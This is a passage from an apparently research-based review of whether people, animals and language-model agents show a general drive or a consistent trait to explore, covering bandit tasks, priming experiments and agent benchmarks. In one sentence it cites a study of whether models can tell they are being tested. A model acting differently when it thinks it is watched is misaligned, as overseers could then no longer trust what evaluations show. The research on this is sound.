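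Researchers can also control an animal's upbringing. The 60 birds in *Gender and Personality Differences in Response to Social Stressors in Great Tits* were taken from wild nests at ten days old and raised by hand on the same diet and in the same kind of cage, so unequal opportunities to explore probably don't explain later differences between them. With people, it is hard to rule out that those who explore a lot in daily life simply live in more varied places.

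Genetic data can show whether different behaviours share inherited causes. If the same genes make birds both more exploratory and more aggressive, natural selection for exploration alone will also tend to increase aggression. *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints* (Dochtermann and Dingemanse, 2013) combined genetic estimates from many studies and calculated that, because of such links, behaviour can evolve an average of 33% less in response to selection. So some of the correlation between behaviours is genetic. This average covers behaviour in general, so it doesn't show that exploration in one setting has the same genetic basis as exploration in another.

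*Repeatable and heritable behavioural variation in a wild cooperative breeder* measured two kinds of exploration in a wild species in which some individuals help to raise others' young. Exploration of a novel environment had a heritability of 0.17, and by the study's estimate, genes accounted for about 65% of the lasting differences between individuals in that score. Exploration of a novel object had a heritability below 0.01. The two kinds of exploration therefore seem to have different causes, although the study could have missed a genetic effect on the novel-object score if that score was very noisy.

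## What weak correlations show about a general drive to explore

People who explore a lot in one task often don't in another, and the same seems to be true of animals. This could be taken as evidence against a general drive to explore, by the following argument:

1. If a drive to explore operated in every kind of task, the people who explored most in one task would also explore most in others.
2. They mostly don't.
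3. Therefore, people have no such drive.

The evidence broadly supports the claim that people explore inconsistently across tasks, although measurement error hides some agreement. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a general drive to explore would make people consistent. Anvari and colleagues state a version of this assumption when they say that a search process shared by all domains should make people explore to a similar degree in different contexts. Elsewhere they add the condition that the tendency to explore must also be trait-like. The argument needs this condition because correlations measure differences between individuals, and a drive can be strong in everyone. Even with the condition, the argument works only against an exploration trait.

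Appetite is a useful comparison. Suppose people who eat larger breakfasts are no more likely than anyone else to eat larger dinners. The sizes of the two meals would be uncorrelated, but we wouldn't conclude that people have no general drive to eat.

### What a score is made of

A person's score on one exploration task is the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + task effect + individual effect + individual-by-task effect + error

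Suppose the uncertainty bonus averages 1.0 across many people and tasks, and one player scores 1.2 in a restless bandit. Her score might be the overall mean of 1.0, minus 0.1 because people are generally less drawn to the unknown in this task, plus 0.1 because she explores more than others across tasks, plus 0.3 because this task makes her especially curious, minus 0.1 for chance variation that day.

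An exploration drive concerns the overall mean. If the drive exists, the mean lies well above zero, where zero stands for a person who is indifferent to information, and the task effects are too small to cancel it. An exploration trait concerns the variance of the individual effect, which is large if some people explore more than others wherever they are. When all tasks have the same variances, the expected correlation between any two of them is

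correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + task-specific variance + error variance)

The shared variance is the variance of the individual effect, and the task-specific variance is the variance of the individual-by-task effect. The formula doesn't include the overall mean or the task effects, so we can't infer them from correlations between tasks.

A test for a drive also needs a measure on which zero means no drive. An uncertainty bonus meets this requirement, but a switch rate doesn't, because people who are indifferent to information also switch. Anvari and colleagues' study was well designed to test for a trait, but its counts can't show whether people have a drive.

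### A strong drive with a correlation of 0.10

In an invented population, the mean bonus is 1.0, the shared variance is 0.01, the task-specific variance is 0.04 and the error variance is 0.05. The correlation between any two tasks is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.05) = 0.10, so a researcher would find almost no sign of a trait.

Yet practically everyone in this population seeks information in every task. Without the error, people's bonuses in a task have a variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of 0.22, so zero is about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the bonuses follow a bell curve and the task effects are negligible, only about 4 people in a million have a negative bonus in a given task. Over ten tasks, at most about 40 in a million have a negative bonus in at least one.

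Changing only the mean gives very different populations with identical correlations.

| Mean bonus | Correlation between tasks | People with a positive bonus in a given task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 81% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 1% |

The invented variances are plausible. They imply a retest reliability of 0.5, because half of the variance in a score lasts from one session to the next. Witte and colleagues found about the same reliability for directed exploration in two of their three tasks. Moderate stability within a task and weak agreement between tasks are therefore compatible with both a nearly universal drive to explore and a population that avoids the unknown.

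Research on attention offers a parallel. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* argues that nobody is truly faster in that case. If so, people can't differ very much in how much they slow down. For example, if the average slowing is 60 milliseconds and people's true effects follow a bell curve with 99% of them above zero, the standard deviation can be at most about 26 milliseconds. These differences are small compared with the noise from trial to trial, so even with hundreds of participants, researchers struggle to establish how strongly such tasks correlate.

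A universal effect can still be a good measure of how individuals differ. *A comparison between different variants of the spatial Stroop task* cites an experiment with 287 people in which the average effect was 2.96 standard deviations above zero, so almost everyone showed it, and the scores still had an internal reliability of 0.77. A population could therefore have both a strong drive to explore and a strong exploration trait, so finding the trait would not be evidence against the drive, nor would failing to find it be evidence for the drive.

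### Correlations without any interest in information

The opposite case is also possible. Suppose nobody cares about information. In two different games, every player chooses the machine that looks better, except when her attention lapses and she chooses either machine with equal probability. Lapses affect 20% of choices on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, and each person lapses equally often in both games.

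Half of the lapses lead to the worse-looking machine, so players pick it 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each game has 100 choices, luck adds some noise to these rates, and the correlation between the two games is 0.74. A researcher who counted choices of the worse-looking machine as exploration would report a strong exploration trait, even though no player had tried to learn anything. Even if only a quarter of the variance in lapse rates carried over between games, the correlation would be 0.19, higher than most that Anvari and colleagues found.

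Poor memory can have the same effect and probably explains part of the agreement that Witte and colleagues found between value weights in three bandit tasks.

*Lower Attentional Skills predict increased exploratory foraging patterns* describes a possible case outside bandit tasks. The researchers gave 87 children two minutes to find drawings of bells among other silhouettes on a page, and also asked them to name as many animals as they could. They expected children with weaker attention to explore more in both searches, and, as the title states, weaker attention did predict more exploration. If a distractible child jumps around the page and also jumps from farm animals to fish, her two exploration scores will agree whether or not she wants to discover anything.

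### How whole groups behave

Evidence about a drive has to come from average behaviour and from the share of people who seek information. In the horizon task, 83% of the Princeton students and 57% of the Arizona students sought more information in long games than in short ones, and noise probably made both figures too low. If half of the variance in these scores were noise and people's true effects followed a bell curve, the shares would rise to about 90% and 61%. Only the Princeton figure would then fit a nearly universal drive.

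Whether people favour or avoid uncertain options also depends on the task. Witte and colleagues' participants on average favoured uncertain machines in the two-armed bandit but avoided them in the restless bandit. If these people had any general attraction to the unknown, something about the restless bandit outweighed it.

A habit could hide a drive to explore. A player who tends to repeat her last choice will neglect the other machines, and this may look like a dislike of uncertainty in a model that has no term for repetition, even though she might be curious. But if supporters of a general drive explained away every unfavourable result this way, no result could count against it. A fair test would offer information that is free, harmless and separate from the reward. If most people in several such tasks were indifferent to the information or avoided it, there would be little reason to believe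 in a general drive.

The experiment in which people could reveal one of two prizes came close to these conditions and provides the best support for a drive. But a drive, by definition, requires nearly everyone to seek information, and 71% favoured the more uncertain prize when playing for gains and only 55% when playing with losses.

### One search changing another

Correlations can't show whether different kinds of search share a mechanism. In *Search in External and Internal Spaces*, Hills, Todd and Goldstone (2008) tested this more directly by having 41 Indiana University students play a spatial game and then a word game for class credit. The spatial game affected how they played the word game.

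In the word game, a student saw six letters, such as SULMPA, and typed words of at least four letters made from them, such as "slap" and "plum". She could move on whenever she liked, but she had to wait 15 seconds for the next set and could not return. Words in each set became harder to find as she used them up, like berries on a bush that is being picked. The students worked on three letter sets before the spatial game, and afterwards had to find 30 words in as many sets as they needed.

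In the spatial game, students steered an icon around a blank screen for five two-minute rounds, looking for hidden pixels that changed colour when the icon passed over them. Each screen had about 3,120 rewarding pixels, arranged in four large patches for 19 students and in 624 tiny patches for 22 others. The students adapted to the arrangement they found. After hitting a rewarding pixel, those with large patches turned by an average of 30 degrees, which kept them nearby, while those with tiny patches turned by about 20 degrees.

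The layout also seemed to affect the word game. Beforehand, the two groups had spent similar times on each letter set, about 86 seconds on average. Afterwards, students who had searched large patches stayed about 17 seconds longer than before, and the others left about 16 seconds sooner. This is a large difference, 0.83 standard deviations. Students with large patches had also found far more pixels (an average of 2,185, against 816), but neither this nor the number of keys they had pressed explained the result.

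Individual differences also seemed to carry over, as students who covered more of the screen left letter sets sooner. After allowing for the layout, the test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.33 in magnitude, but with 41 people the true value could be from about 0.02 to 0.58.

In *The Central Executive as a Search Process*, Hills, Todd and Goldstone (2010) repeated the experiment but gave each person the letter sets in a random order. The 35 students who had searched large patches spent 85.6 seconds on each letter set, compared with 70.0 seconds for the 32 who had searched tiny ones. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, smaller than before but in the same direction.

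Hills and colleagues also compared each word with the one before it by counting the pairs of neighbouring letters they shared. Matching first and last letters counted too, so "boat" and "bolt" share three (the initial "b", the pair "bo" and the final "t"). Successive words were less similar after large patches. Hills and colleagues interpret this as persistence, because a student who keeps rearranging the same letters in her head ends up further from her last answer. But they had considered three ways students might search for words. One implied no difference in similarity, and another implied more similar words after large patches. Any of these results could therefore have fit a shared search process, so the similarity result is weaker support for one than the times are.

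In a further experiment, 41 students could see all the rewarding pixels and only had to collect them. The layout no longer had a significant effect on the word game, although it changed the students' paths more than before. Hills and colleagues conclude that the effect requires actual searching, where a person must decide when to stay and when to move on. They may be right, but the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence for this, because a sample of 41 has less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations.

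#### A larger test

In a registered report, *Priming exploration across domains*, Anvari and Marchiori (2021) tested the same idea with a different spatial game. Their 339 participants each clicked on 80 tiles in a grid of 400, of which about 80 contained points. The points were either in a few clusters or far apart. The layout had a large effect on how people searched the grid (1.38 standard deviations) but no visible effect on the word game. Participants spent less time on each letter set after the grid game than before it, by about 33 seconds if the points had been clustered and 32 seconds if they had been far apart.

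The result rules out an effect as large as 0.36 standard deviations. Anvari and Marchiori chose this limit because the 2008 experiment would have had only a 20% chance of detecting an effect that small. The test is less decisive in seconds, because times varied much more between people than in the 2010 experiment. The data rule out the 33-second difference found in 2008, but they are compatible with clusters making people stay up to about 15 seconds longer, which is almost as large as the difference Hills and colleagues found in 2010.

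The correlations between the two games are stronger evidence against a general trait. If one trait shaped behaviour in both games, people who made choices close together on the grid would also spend longer on each letter set, so distance on the grid would correlate negatively with time per letter set. The four correlations were all slightly positive, from 0.04 to 0.08, and the plausible value most favourable to a trait was only −0.07. The earlier result of 0.33 may have been due to chance in a small sample.

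The games also differed in how long it took to leave. In the original spatial game, moving to a new area took time, whereas on the grid a player could jump anywhere with one click. Anvari and Marchiori also left out the 15-second wait between letter sets. A process that weighs the time lost by leaving against the benefit of staying may therefore have had little effect on players' choices in their version.

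A closer replication had ambiguous results. According to Anvari and Marchiori, Mekern used the original tasks in a 2017 master's thesis and found the opposite effect on the word game. But people in that study had also searched the spatial layouts in the opposite way, turning less when the rewards were clustered. If the two reversals are linked, the thesis supports the original idea. The average effect across the three earlier studies is 0.64 standard deviations if the thesis is counted as support, but 0.26 and no longer statistically significant if it is counted as evidence against the idea. Mekern also put a six-minute task between the two games, which could have weakened any effect.

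Other researchers have found related effects with different tasks. In *Concepts in Space* (2023), Malaie, Karimi and colleagues asked people to connect a dot on a touchscreen either to one other dot or to several. Those who connected it to several later produced more words from two-letter prompts, in both English and Persian. *Divergent and Convergent Creativity Are Different Kinds of Foraging* (2024) reports that people who had searched for scattered places on a city map did better at thinking of many ideas and worse at finding a single answer, while people who had kept returning to one place showed the reverse. Both experiments suggest that movement in space can affect thought, but they support a shared search process only indirectly, because they measured how well people performed rather than when people chose to leave one source for another.

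Even a well-established priming effect would not show that people have a general drive to explore. Hills and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on expectations, so someone who has just searched a world with large patches expects words to come in rich patches too. A person who wanted only points, and had no wish to learn anything, could carry over the same expectation. Priming would show that people use the same process in both searches, but not that the process favours exploring. The clearest test of that shared process would be a large replication with the original spatial game and the 15-second wait. If it found no effect, little behavioural evidence for a shared process would remain.

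### Shared brain chemistry and genes

The priming experiments grew out of a biological argument. In 2006, Thomas Hills proposed that mechanisms that controlled the search for food later also came to control attention and thought. According to Hills and colleagues' summary of the evidence, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, adjusts food-related behaviour in species from nematode worms to mammals. In people, dopamine also affects goal-directed thinking, and illnesses that disrupt dopamine, such as Parkinson's disease, also disrupt goal-directed behaviour.

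They also describe how dopamine could regulate many kinds of search. Short bursts of dopamine let new information into working memory, while a slowly changing background level dampens the response to those bursts. Attention therefore stays on its current object when the background level is high and wanders when it is low. This doesn't depend on whether the object is a patch of ground or a set of letters, so raising the level could shift someone towards exploiting in either task, and lowering it could shift them towards exploring. Noradrenaline, which reaches much of the brain's outer layer from a small region in the brainstem, may have a similar function.

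This is the best case for a domain-general mechanism, since it explains why such different activities might share one. However, Hills and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may have duplicated the mechanism, producing separate systems that use the same chemistry but work independently. A worm and a person could then have inherited the same circuit from a common ancestor, even if the person's search for words had no connection with her search for food. Magnetic stimulation also reduced only directed exploration, which would be surprising if a single mechanism controlled all exploration.

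The argument also makes it hard to separate exploration from distraction. Hills and colleagues (2008) write that low dopamine leads to "more exploratory or inattentive behavior". In a theory of search, mind-wandering and curiosity may involve the same mechanism. But an exploration drive is a tendency to seek information, and a person whose attention drifts isn't seeking anything.

Brain imaging is similarly limited, because it can show where the brain processes exploratory decisions without showing that people are generally inclined to make them. *Meta-Analysis Reveals That Explore-Exploit Decisions are Dissociable by Activation* combines imaging studies and reports that activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex, insula and cingulate cortex distinguishes decisions to explore from decisions to exploit. These labels are also imprecise, because researchers usually count any choice of an option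 with lower or unknown expected value as exploratory, even if it was a mistake.

Genetic evidence is also easy to misread. Anvari and colleagues cite claims that genetic variation affects how strongly uncertainty guides people's exploration and how fast they learn in bandit tasks. Such studies compare people with different versions of a gene, so they are evidence about why people differ in exploration. They would find nothing if everyone had the same genes for a drive to explore. Similarly, genes give people two legs, but when someone has fewer, the cause is more often an accident or illness than a genetic difference.

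Experiments that change brain chemistry could better test the shared mechanism. If a drug altered exploration in bandit tasks but had no effect, in large samples, on when people left patches of food or sets of letters, that would count against Hills's proposal.

### Adding up many weak measures

Supporters of an exploration trait can use an argument from an older debate about personality. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation only weakly predicted her honesty in another. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that such weak correlations, seldom much above 0.3, were typical of personality research, and that psychologists had underestimated how much situations affect behavior. Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single action, like a single exam question, is a poor measure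 of a person, but an average over many actions can be a good one.

The arithmetic favours Epstein. If k tasks have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their total is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If ten exploration tasks correlate with each other at 0.15 on average, the total score across them has a reliability of 10 × 0.15 / (1 + 9 × 0.15) = 0.64. This means that people's totals on the ten tasks would correlate at 0.64 with their totals on ten other tasks of the same kind. The total is more reliable than a single score because a person's general tendency to explore affects all ten scores, while their tendencies on particular tasks and the measurement errors largely cancel.

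The total would still predict her behavior in any particular situation poorly, correlating at only about 0.31 with her score on an eleventh task. Even a total from an unlimited number of tasks would correlate at only 0.39. Epstein and Mischel can both be right, because how much a person explores over a year may be predictable even when her choice of restaurant tonight is not.

It is less clear whether this reply applies to exploration. The average correlation of 0.15 is an assumption, and most of the correlations between Anvari and colleagues' tasks were lower. With an average of 0.05, ten tasks would give a reliability of only 0.34, and reaching 0.64 would take about 34 tasks. The total must also measure exploration. If attention and memory cause the small correlations, adding more tasks will make the total a more precise measure of attention and memory.

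The aggregation argument would fail for exploration if the average correlation fell towards zero as researchers added more varied tasks. It would also fail if the total score across tasks predicted performance on a memory test better than it predicted exploration in a new task. Even if the argument holds, it can only support the claim that people differ consistently in how much they explore. The reliability of the total doesn't show whether the average person seeks information or avoids it, however many tasks researchers add.

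### Strategies fitted to each environment

A rival view is that people have no general level of exploration, because they search in whatever way suits the task. Hills contrasts a general process with a mind that works like a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each kind of problem. If a person uses different tools for a bandit task and a job search, we have no reason to expect them to explore consistently across the two.

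People quickly adjust how far they search to the layout of rewards. On Anvari and Marchiori's grid, participants with clustered rewards clicked about 1.5 tiles away after finding points and 4.2 tiles away after finding none. When the rewards lay far apart, the two distances were nearly equal, at 4.5 and 4.3 tiles. Both groups had the same instructions, grid and number of clicks. A measure of exploration based on distance would therefore depend heavily on where the experimenter had put the points.

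The factor models are also compatible with this view. According to *Self-guided transitions and creative idea search*, a model with one factor per task best fit von Helversen and colleagues' data on fishing, hiring and bandits. However, the three factors were correlated. Completely separate strategies would not produce that correlation unless a shared influence, such as attention or general ability, connected them.

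People who explore inconsistently across tasks may still be using the same strategy. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2019), in *Search as a simple take-the-best heuristic*, studied people who explored a space of solutions step by step and then settled on one. A single rule, which considered one cue at a time and ignored the rest, could reproduce a variety of search patterns in both rich and poor environments. Someone who always followed that rule might search for a long time in one environment and stop early in another.

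Differences in exploration are harder to explain as sensible adaptation when tasks differ only in small details of presentation. In *Similarities and differences in spatial and non-spatial cognitive maps*, people explored squares differently from striped patterns, although the rewards followed the same rules. The researchers suggest that people could see how the squares related to one another but had to work this out for the patterns. If so, people were responding to how hard the problem looked, which would be compatible with the view that they adapt their strategy to the task. But if any change in wording, colours or buttons can prompt a new strategy, that view no longer predicts how people will explore.

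This view is testable only if it predicts in advance which features of a task should change how people explore, such as the time or effort needed to move, the number of choices left or the usefulness of information. Researchers could then match two dissimilar tasks on those features. People's rank order in exploration should agree better across these tasks than across two similar-looking tasks that differ on the features. It would count against the view if matching made no difference, or if people kept giving up rewards for information after long experience had taught them that it was useless. If nearly everyone kept doing so, that would be good evidence for a drive to explore.

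## How trained agents explore across different tasks

A trained agent is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training. Most of the agents in this research are language models, which learn to predict text and can play games described to them in words. Researchers have given them many of the tasks that psychologists use on people. Many studies measure how much agents explore on average in each task, but hardly any test whether an agent that explores more than others in one task also does so in the rest.

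### Early results in bandit tasks

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave a written version of the horizon task to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The text described two slot machines in a casino, listed the four payouts so far and asked for a choice. GPT-3 earned about as much as was possible in such a simple game, but did little directed exploration. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, put the description and full history of a bandit task into the prompt and tested whether models would explore without further training. The models rarely explored reliably, although GPT-4 played better with some prompts.

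*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychological experiments. In the horizon task, six of the seven best-known models earned more than people, yet nearly all of them explored less. As in Witte and colleagues' version of the task, the four payouts at the start usually show which machine is better, so exploring adds little.

One of these models, LLaMA-2-70-chat, scored higher than people on random exploration, even though its choices weren't random. Coda-Forno and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word, to zero. At that setting, the same prompt should always produce the same answer. The apparent randomness must have come from details that the scoring formula ignores, such as the order of the payouts or the letters on the machines. Wang and Wilson found fixed responses of this kind in people too.

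All these models are now obsolete, and later work found that models behave differently when they reason before they answer.

### What reasoning and prompting change

The most direct comparison with people is *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*. It tests three ordinary models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1), which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models played 20 games of ten choices each in Gershman's two-armed bandit and made 300 choices in the restless bandit. The paper compares them with 45 people who had played the first task and 31 who had played the second, and fits the same formulas to the models' and people's choices.

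Reasoning increased the models' directed exploration in both tasks. In the two-armed bandit, it brought both directed and random exploration to about human levels. In the restless bandit, the models' directed exploration remained less effective than people's, although some models lost no more reward than people did. The human standard also varies, since participants in Witte and colleagues' restless bandit avoided uncertain machines on average.

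Newer models can still explore very little. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 played a bandit task with two equally good options. People divided their choices almost evenly, but the models almost always began with the same option and stuck to it. At low-randomness settings, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. When one option was better, the models chose it at least 95% of the time and seldom rechecked the other.

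Raising the temperature made the models switch more, but it didn't make them seek information. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.5 chose the better option only 65% of the time. Prompts can help more than added randomness. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that a model that carries out an established exploration algorithm can do substantially better than one whose prompt merely leaves room for exploration.

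The wording of the options matters too. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports in its subtitle that the meanings of words bias how models explore and exploit. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploring and exploiting separately. All their models were worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best option from existing data, but they were helpful at suggesting which options to try when there were very many and their names were meaningful. The same model can therefore look like a poor explorer when choosing between machines called F and J, and a good one when the options have informative names.

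### A game of combinations

Bandit tasks offer a fixed set of options, whereas much real exploration involves finding out what the options are. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the video game *Little Alchemy 2*, which has 720 elements. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to discover others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, or about one in 75, so players do better if they guess sensibly.

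In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average. Two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 discovered 9 and 25, and GPT-4o discovered 35. The 2024 reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

Pan and colleagues explain these results by two influences on a player's choices. The first is an element's uncertainty, which they define as

uncertainty = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t is how often the player has already used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element has an uncertainty of 2.1 and one that the player has used nine times has 0.7. The second influence is empowerment, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. The ordinary models gave empowerment almost no weight and relied mainly on uncertainty, while o1 gave both a lot of weight.

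Ordinary models therefore seem to pursue uncertainty in this game, although similar models do little directed exploration in bandits. But the two tasks measure uncertainty differently, and the measure in the game depends only on how rarely a player has used an element. A higher temperature increased the weight of this measure in the models' choices, which could happen just because a more random player repeats old combinations less. Choosing an empowering element isn't quite exploration either, since a player may want it for what she can make with it, whether or not she learns anything.

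Pan and colleagues also found that activity in the larger LLaMA model best matched uncertainty in layer 2 and empowerment in layer 72. The model's choices were easiest to predict from the first layer, so they suggest that it chooses an element before it has processed empowerment. Suppressing the empowerment signal reduced the influence of empowerment on the model's choices. Suppressing the uncertainty signal made most of its moves invalid, so that experiment can't show whether the signal drives exploration in particular.

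Ordinary models also explore too little on tasks other than bandits. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports greedy behaviour on several interactive tasks, with conclusions checked on 50 random versions of each. But o1 found far more than people did in the combination game, so the average for one task is a poor guide to the average for another.

### Training agents on bandits

Developers can also train models to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) compares two training methods. In one, the model imitates an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest sum of estimated reward and uncertainty bonus. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model plays bandits itself, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a higher score. The paper tests the trained models on longer games and on bandits with a different kind of payout. According to its subtitle, training produced a bias towards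 exploitation, even though the aim was to improve exploration.

*In-Context Curiosity* (Yang and Chen, 2025) studied transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained only on records of bandit play. These networks did worse when payouts varied more than in their training data. Adding a "curiosity" signal to training, based on how badly a network predicted rewards, made the decline smaller. Yang and Chen describe the results as preliminary.

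Both studies tested whether a skill carries over from some bandit tasks to others. Neither shows that an agent trained on bandits will explore more in a computer game or a library, as it would if it had a general drive to explore.

### ARC-AGI-3

Success in unfamiliar games doesn't necessarily show that an agent has a drive to explore. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) places an agent in small interactive environments that it hasn't seen before. The agent has to act in each environment to learn how it works and what the goal is. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

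In March 2026, AI systems had not mastered the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* attributes this partly to limited exploration strategies. But by October 2026, two research teams had reported strong results on the benchmark's public environments, according to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026). Both teams used specially designed harnesses, which are the software that presents the game to the model and carries out the model's moves.

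Such results show that an agent can explore competently when it has to, but not that it wants information, because an agent that cared only about winning would also have to find out the rules. The scoring even discourages curiosity, since an agent that kept investigating an environment after it understood the goal would get a lower score. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) points out that the preview version, which used the number of actions to break ties, rewarded winning with as little exploration as possible.

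### Do the same models explore more everywhere?

Witte and colleagues fit exploration parameters for people in several tasks and correlated them across individuals, but no published study seems to have done this for language models. Coda-Forno and colleagues ran seven experiments but calculated exploration scores only for the horizon task. The study that compared models with people fit such parameters in two bandits, but it used six models, and with that few a correlation has to reach 0.81 to be statistically significant.

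The closest study is *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 27,803 public records of agents working on tasks such as programming, customer service and web research. The records covered 80 models and 12 kinds of task. Another language model labelled what the agent was doing at each step. Zhao and colleagues then removed the average effects of the task and the harness and tested how consistent each model was.

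In the table, stability is the agreement between two halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task. The last column gives the share of the variance among single runs that comes from differences between models.

| Measure | Stability within a task | Correlation across tasks | Variance between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviour that is retrieval | 0.94 | 0.31 | 11% |
| Share that is planning | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24% |
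| Share that is reflection | 0.90 | 0.71 | 12% |
| Share of words that express curiosity | 0.94 | 0.61 | 24% |

Retrieval is the label closest to exploration. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which introduced the labels, defines it as obtaining task-relevant information from sources such as documents or the web. Its correlation across tasks was 0.31, within the range of 0.12 to 0.39 that Witte and colleagues found for directed exploration in people.

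In studies of people, noisy scores could make the link between tasks look weaker than it is. Noise has little effect here because each model's average comes from many runs, and correcting for the stability of 0.94 raises the correlation only to 0.33. If all the tasks have the same variances, about 31% of the variance in models' averages reflects a general tendency to retrieve information, 63% is specific to the task and 6% is noise. Taken at face value, these figures mean that models differ consistently in how much they retrieve, but most of the difference depends on the task.

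The figure may not reflect a consistent tendency to explore. An agent that opens a file because the job requires it isn't choosing the unknown over the familiar. The labels are also poor. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, they marked 11 as retrieval, while the labelling model marked 5. Their agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A labelling model that makes the same mistakes every time will produce stable scores that measure the wrong thing.

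The retrieval score is also a share of all labelled behaviour, so a model that states a plan at every step will score lower even if it looks things up just as often. Retrieval had a loading of −0.67 on a factor that Zhao and colleagues call "planful". Some of the retrieval score's consistency across tasks may therefore be consistency in planning.

Zhao and colleagues found six factors, and none of them is a tendency to explore. This is only weak evidence against such a tendency, because exploration wasn't among the ten kinds of behaviour they labelled.

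### Curious words

Models' use of curiosity words looks more like a trait, with a correlation of 0.61 across tasks. But these words belong to a factor that Zhao and colleagues call "energetic", which reflects phrases such as "let me check". Newer models score lower on this factor (r = −0.53 with release date), though they may check just as much as older models without saying so.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It measures the curiosity that models express in conversation, and the paper warns that the model used as a judge may confuse curiosity with uncertainty or with continuing the task. Good agreement between judges doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), three models rated how much intention to explore GPT-5.4 expressed in its reasoning about a chemistry problem. Their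 ratings agreed well, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.84, but they covered only what GPT-5.4 wrote, which may differ from what it then tried.

Questionnaires don't solve this problem either. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the average absolute correlation between the six factors and models' answers to a personality questionnaire was only 0.11. Anvari and colleagues found a similar gap between what people say about exploring and what they do.

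### Models as test subjects

A correlation across models is harder to interpret than one across people, partly because many models are closely related. Of Coda-Forno and colleagues' 35 models, 24 were versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. If all 35 were independent, a correlation of 0.33 would be statistically significant. But they come from only six developers or model families, and if each family counts as one independent case, the correlation would have to reach 0.81. Even models from unrelated developers may share habits because they train on much of the same text.

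General ability is another possible cause of correlations. Larger models did better across Coda-Forno and colleagues' tasks. In *FML-bench* (2025), a test of agents that do machine-learning research, those that tried more varied ideas tended to get better results on five tasks, although some of these links were statistically weak. Suppose exploration scores in two tasks correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with ability. Among models of equal ability, the expected correlation is

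(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.02

The apparent exploration trait would then be almost entirely a difference in ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) shows how to check this. Across 37 models, it compares six supposed measures of whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, and it remained so after controlling for model size. Nobody seems to have run this check for exploration.

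Retest correlations also mean less for models than for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between separate runs of a questionnaire. It notes that this differs fundamentally from retesting people, whose mood and memory change between tests. A model that starts each run afresh has no such changes. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends also rewording the task without changing its meaning and checking whether the answers stay the same.

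Finally, a model may already know the task. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a program can generate new payouts for each game, which makes answers hard to memorise. But a model may still have read about the horizon task and learned that good players explore more when they have more choices left. Memory could help even more in *Little Alchemy 2*, because players have published its recipes online. o1 may have recalled some of its 177 discoveries. A related risk with ARC-AGI-3 is that developers can tailor a harness to its public environments.

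Existing data could still give a first answer about consistency. Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments include two other bandit tasks, so researchers could calculate how often each model switched in each of the three and test whether the scores correlate after controlling for model family and size. They could also relabel the records that Zhao and colleagues collected, which cover much newer models, to mark steps in which an agent looked at something it didn't need for the task.

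A new experiment could avoid more of these problems by training the same small network many times from different random starting points and testing every copy on several dissimilar tasks. Because the copies would all have the same training text, size and training method, those factors couldn't explain why some explored more than others. If the copies differed very little, though, their scores would be nearly useless for finding a trait.

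## Whether the human and animal evidence carries over to trained agents

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same agents explore more in every task, so expectations about a general drive to explore in AI rest mostly on theory and on comparisons with people and animals. One main reason to expect such a drive is that information helps with most goals, so an agent that plans might seek it. The other is that an agent that doesn't plan might seek information out of habit, because looking before acting earned rewards during training.

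### Planning and habit

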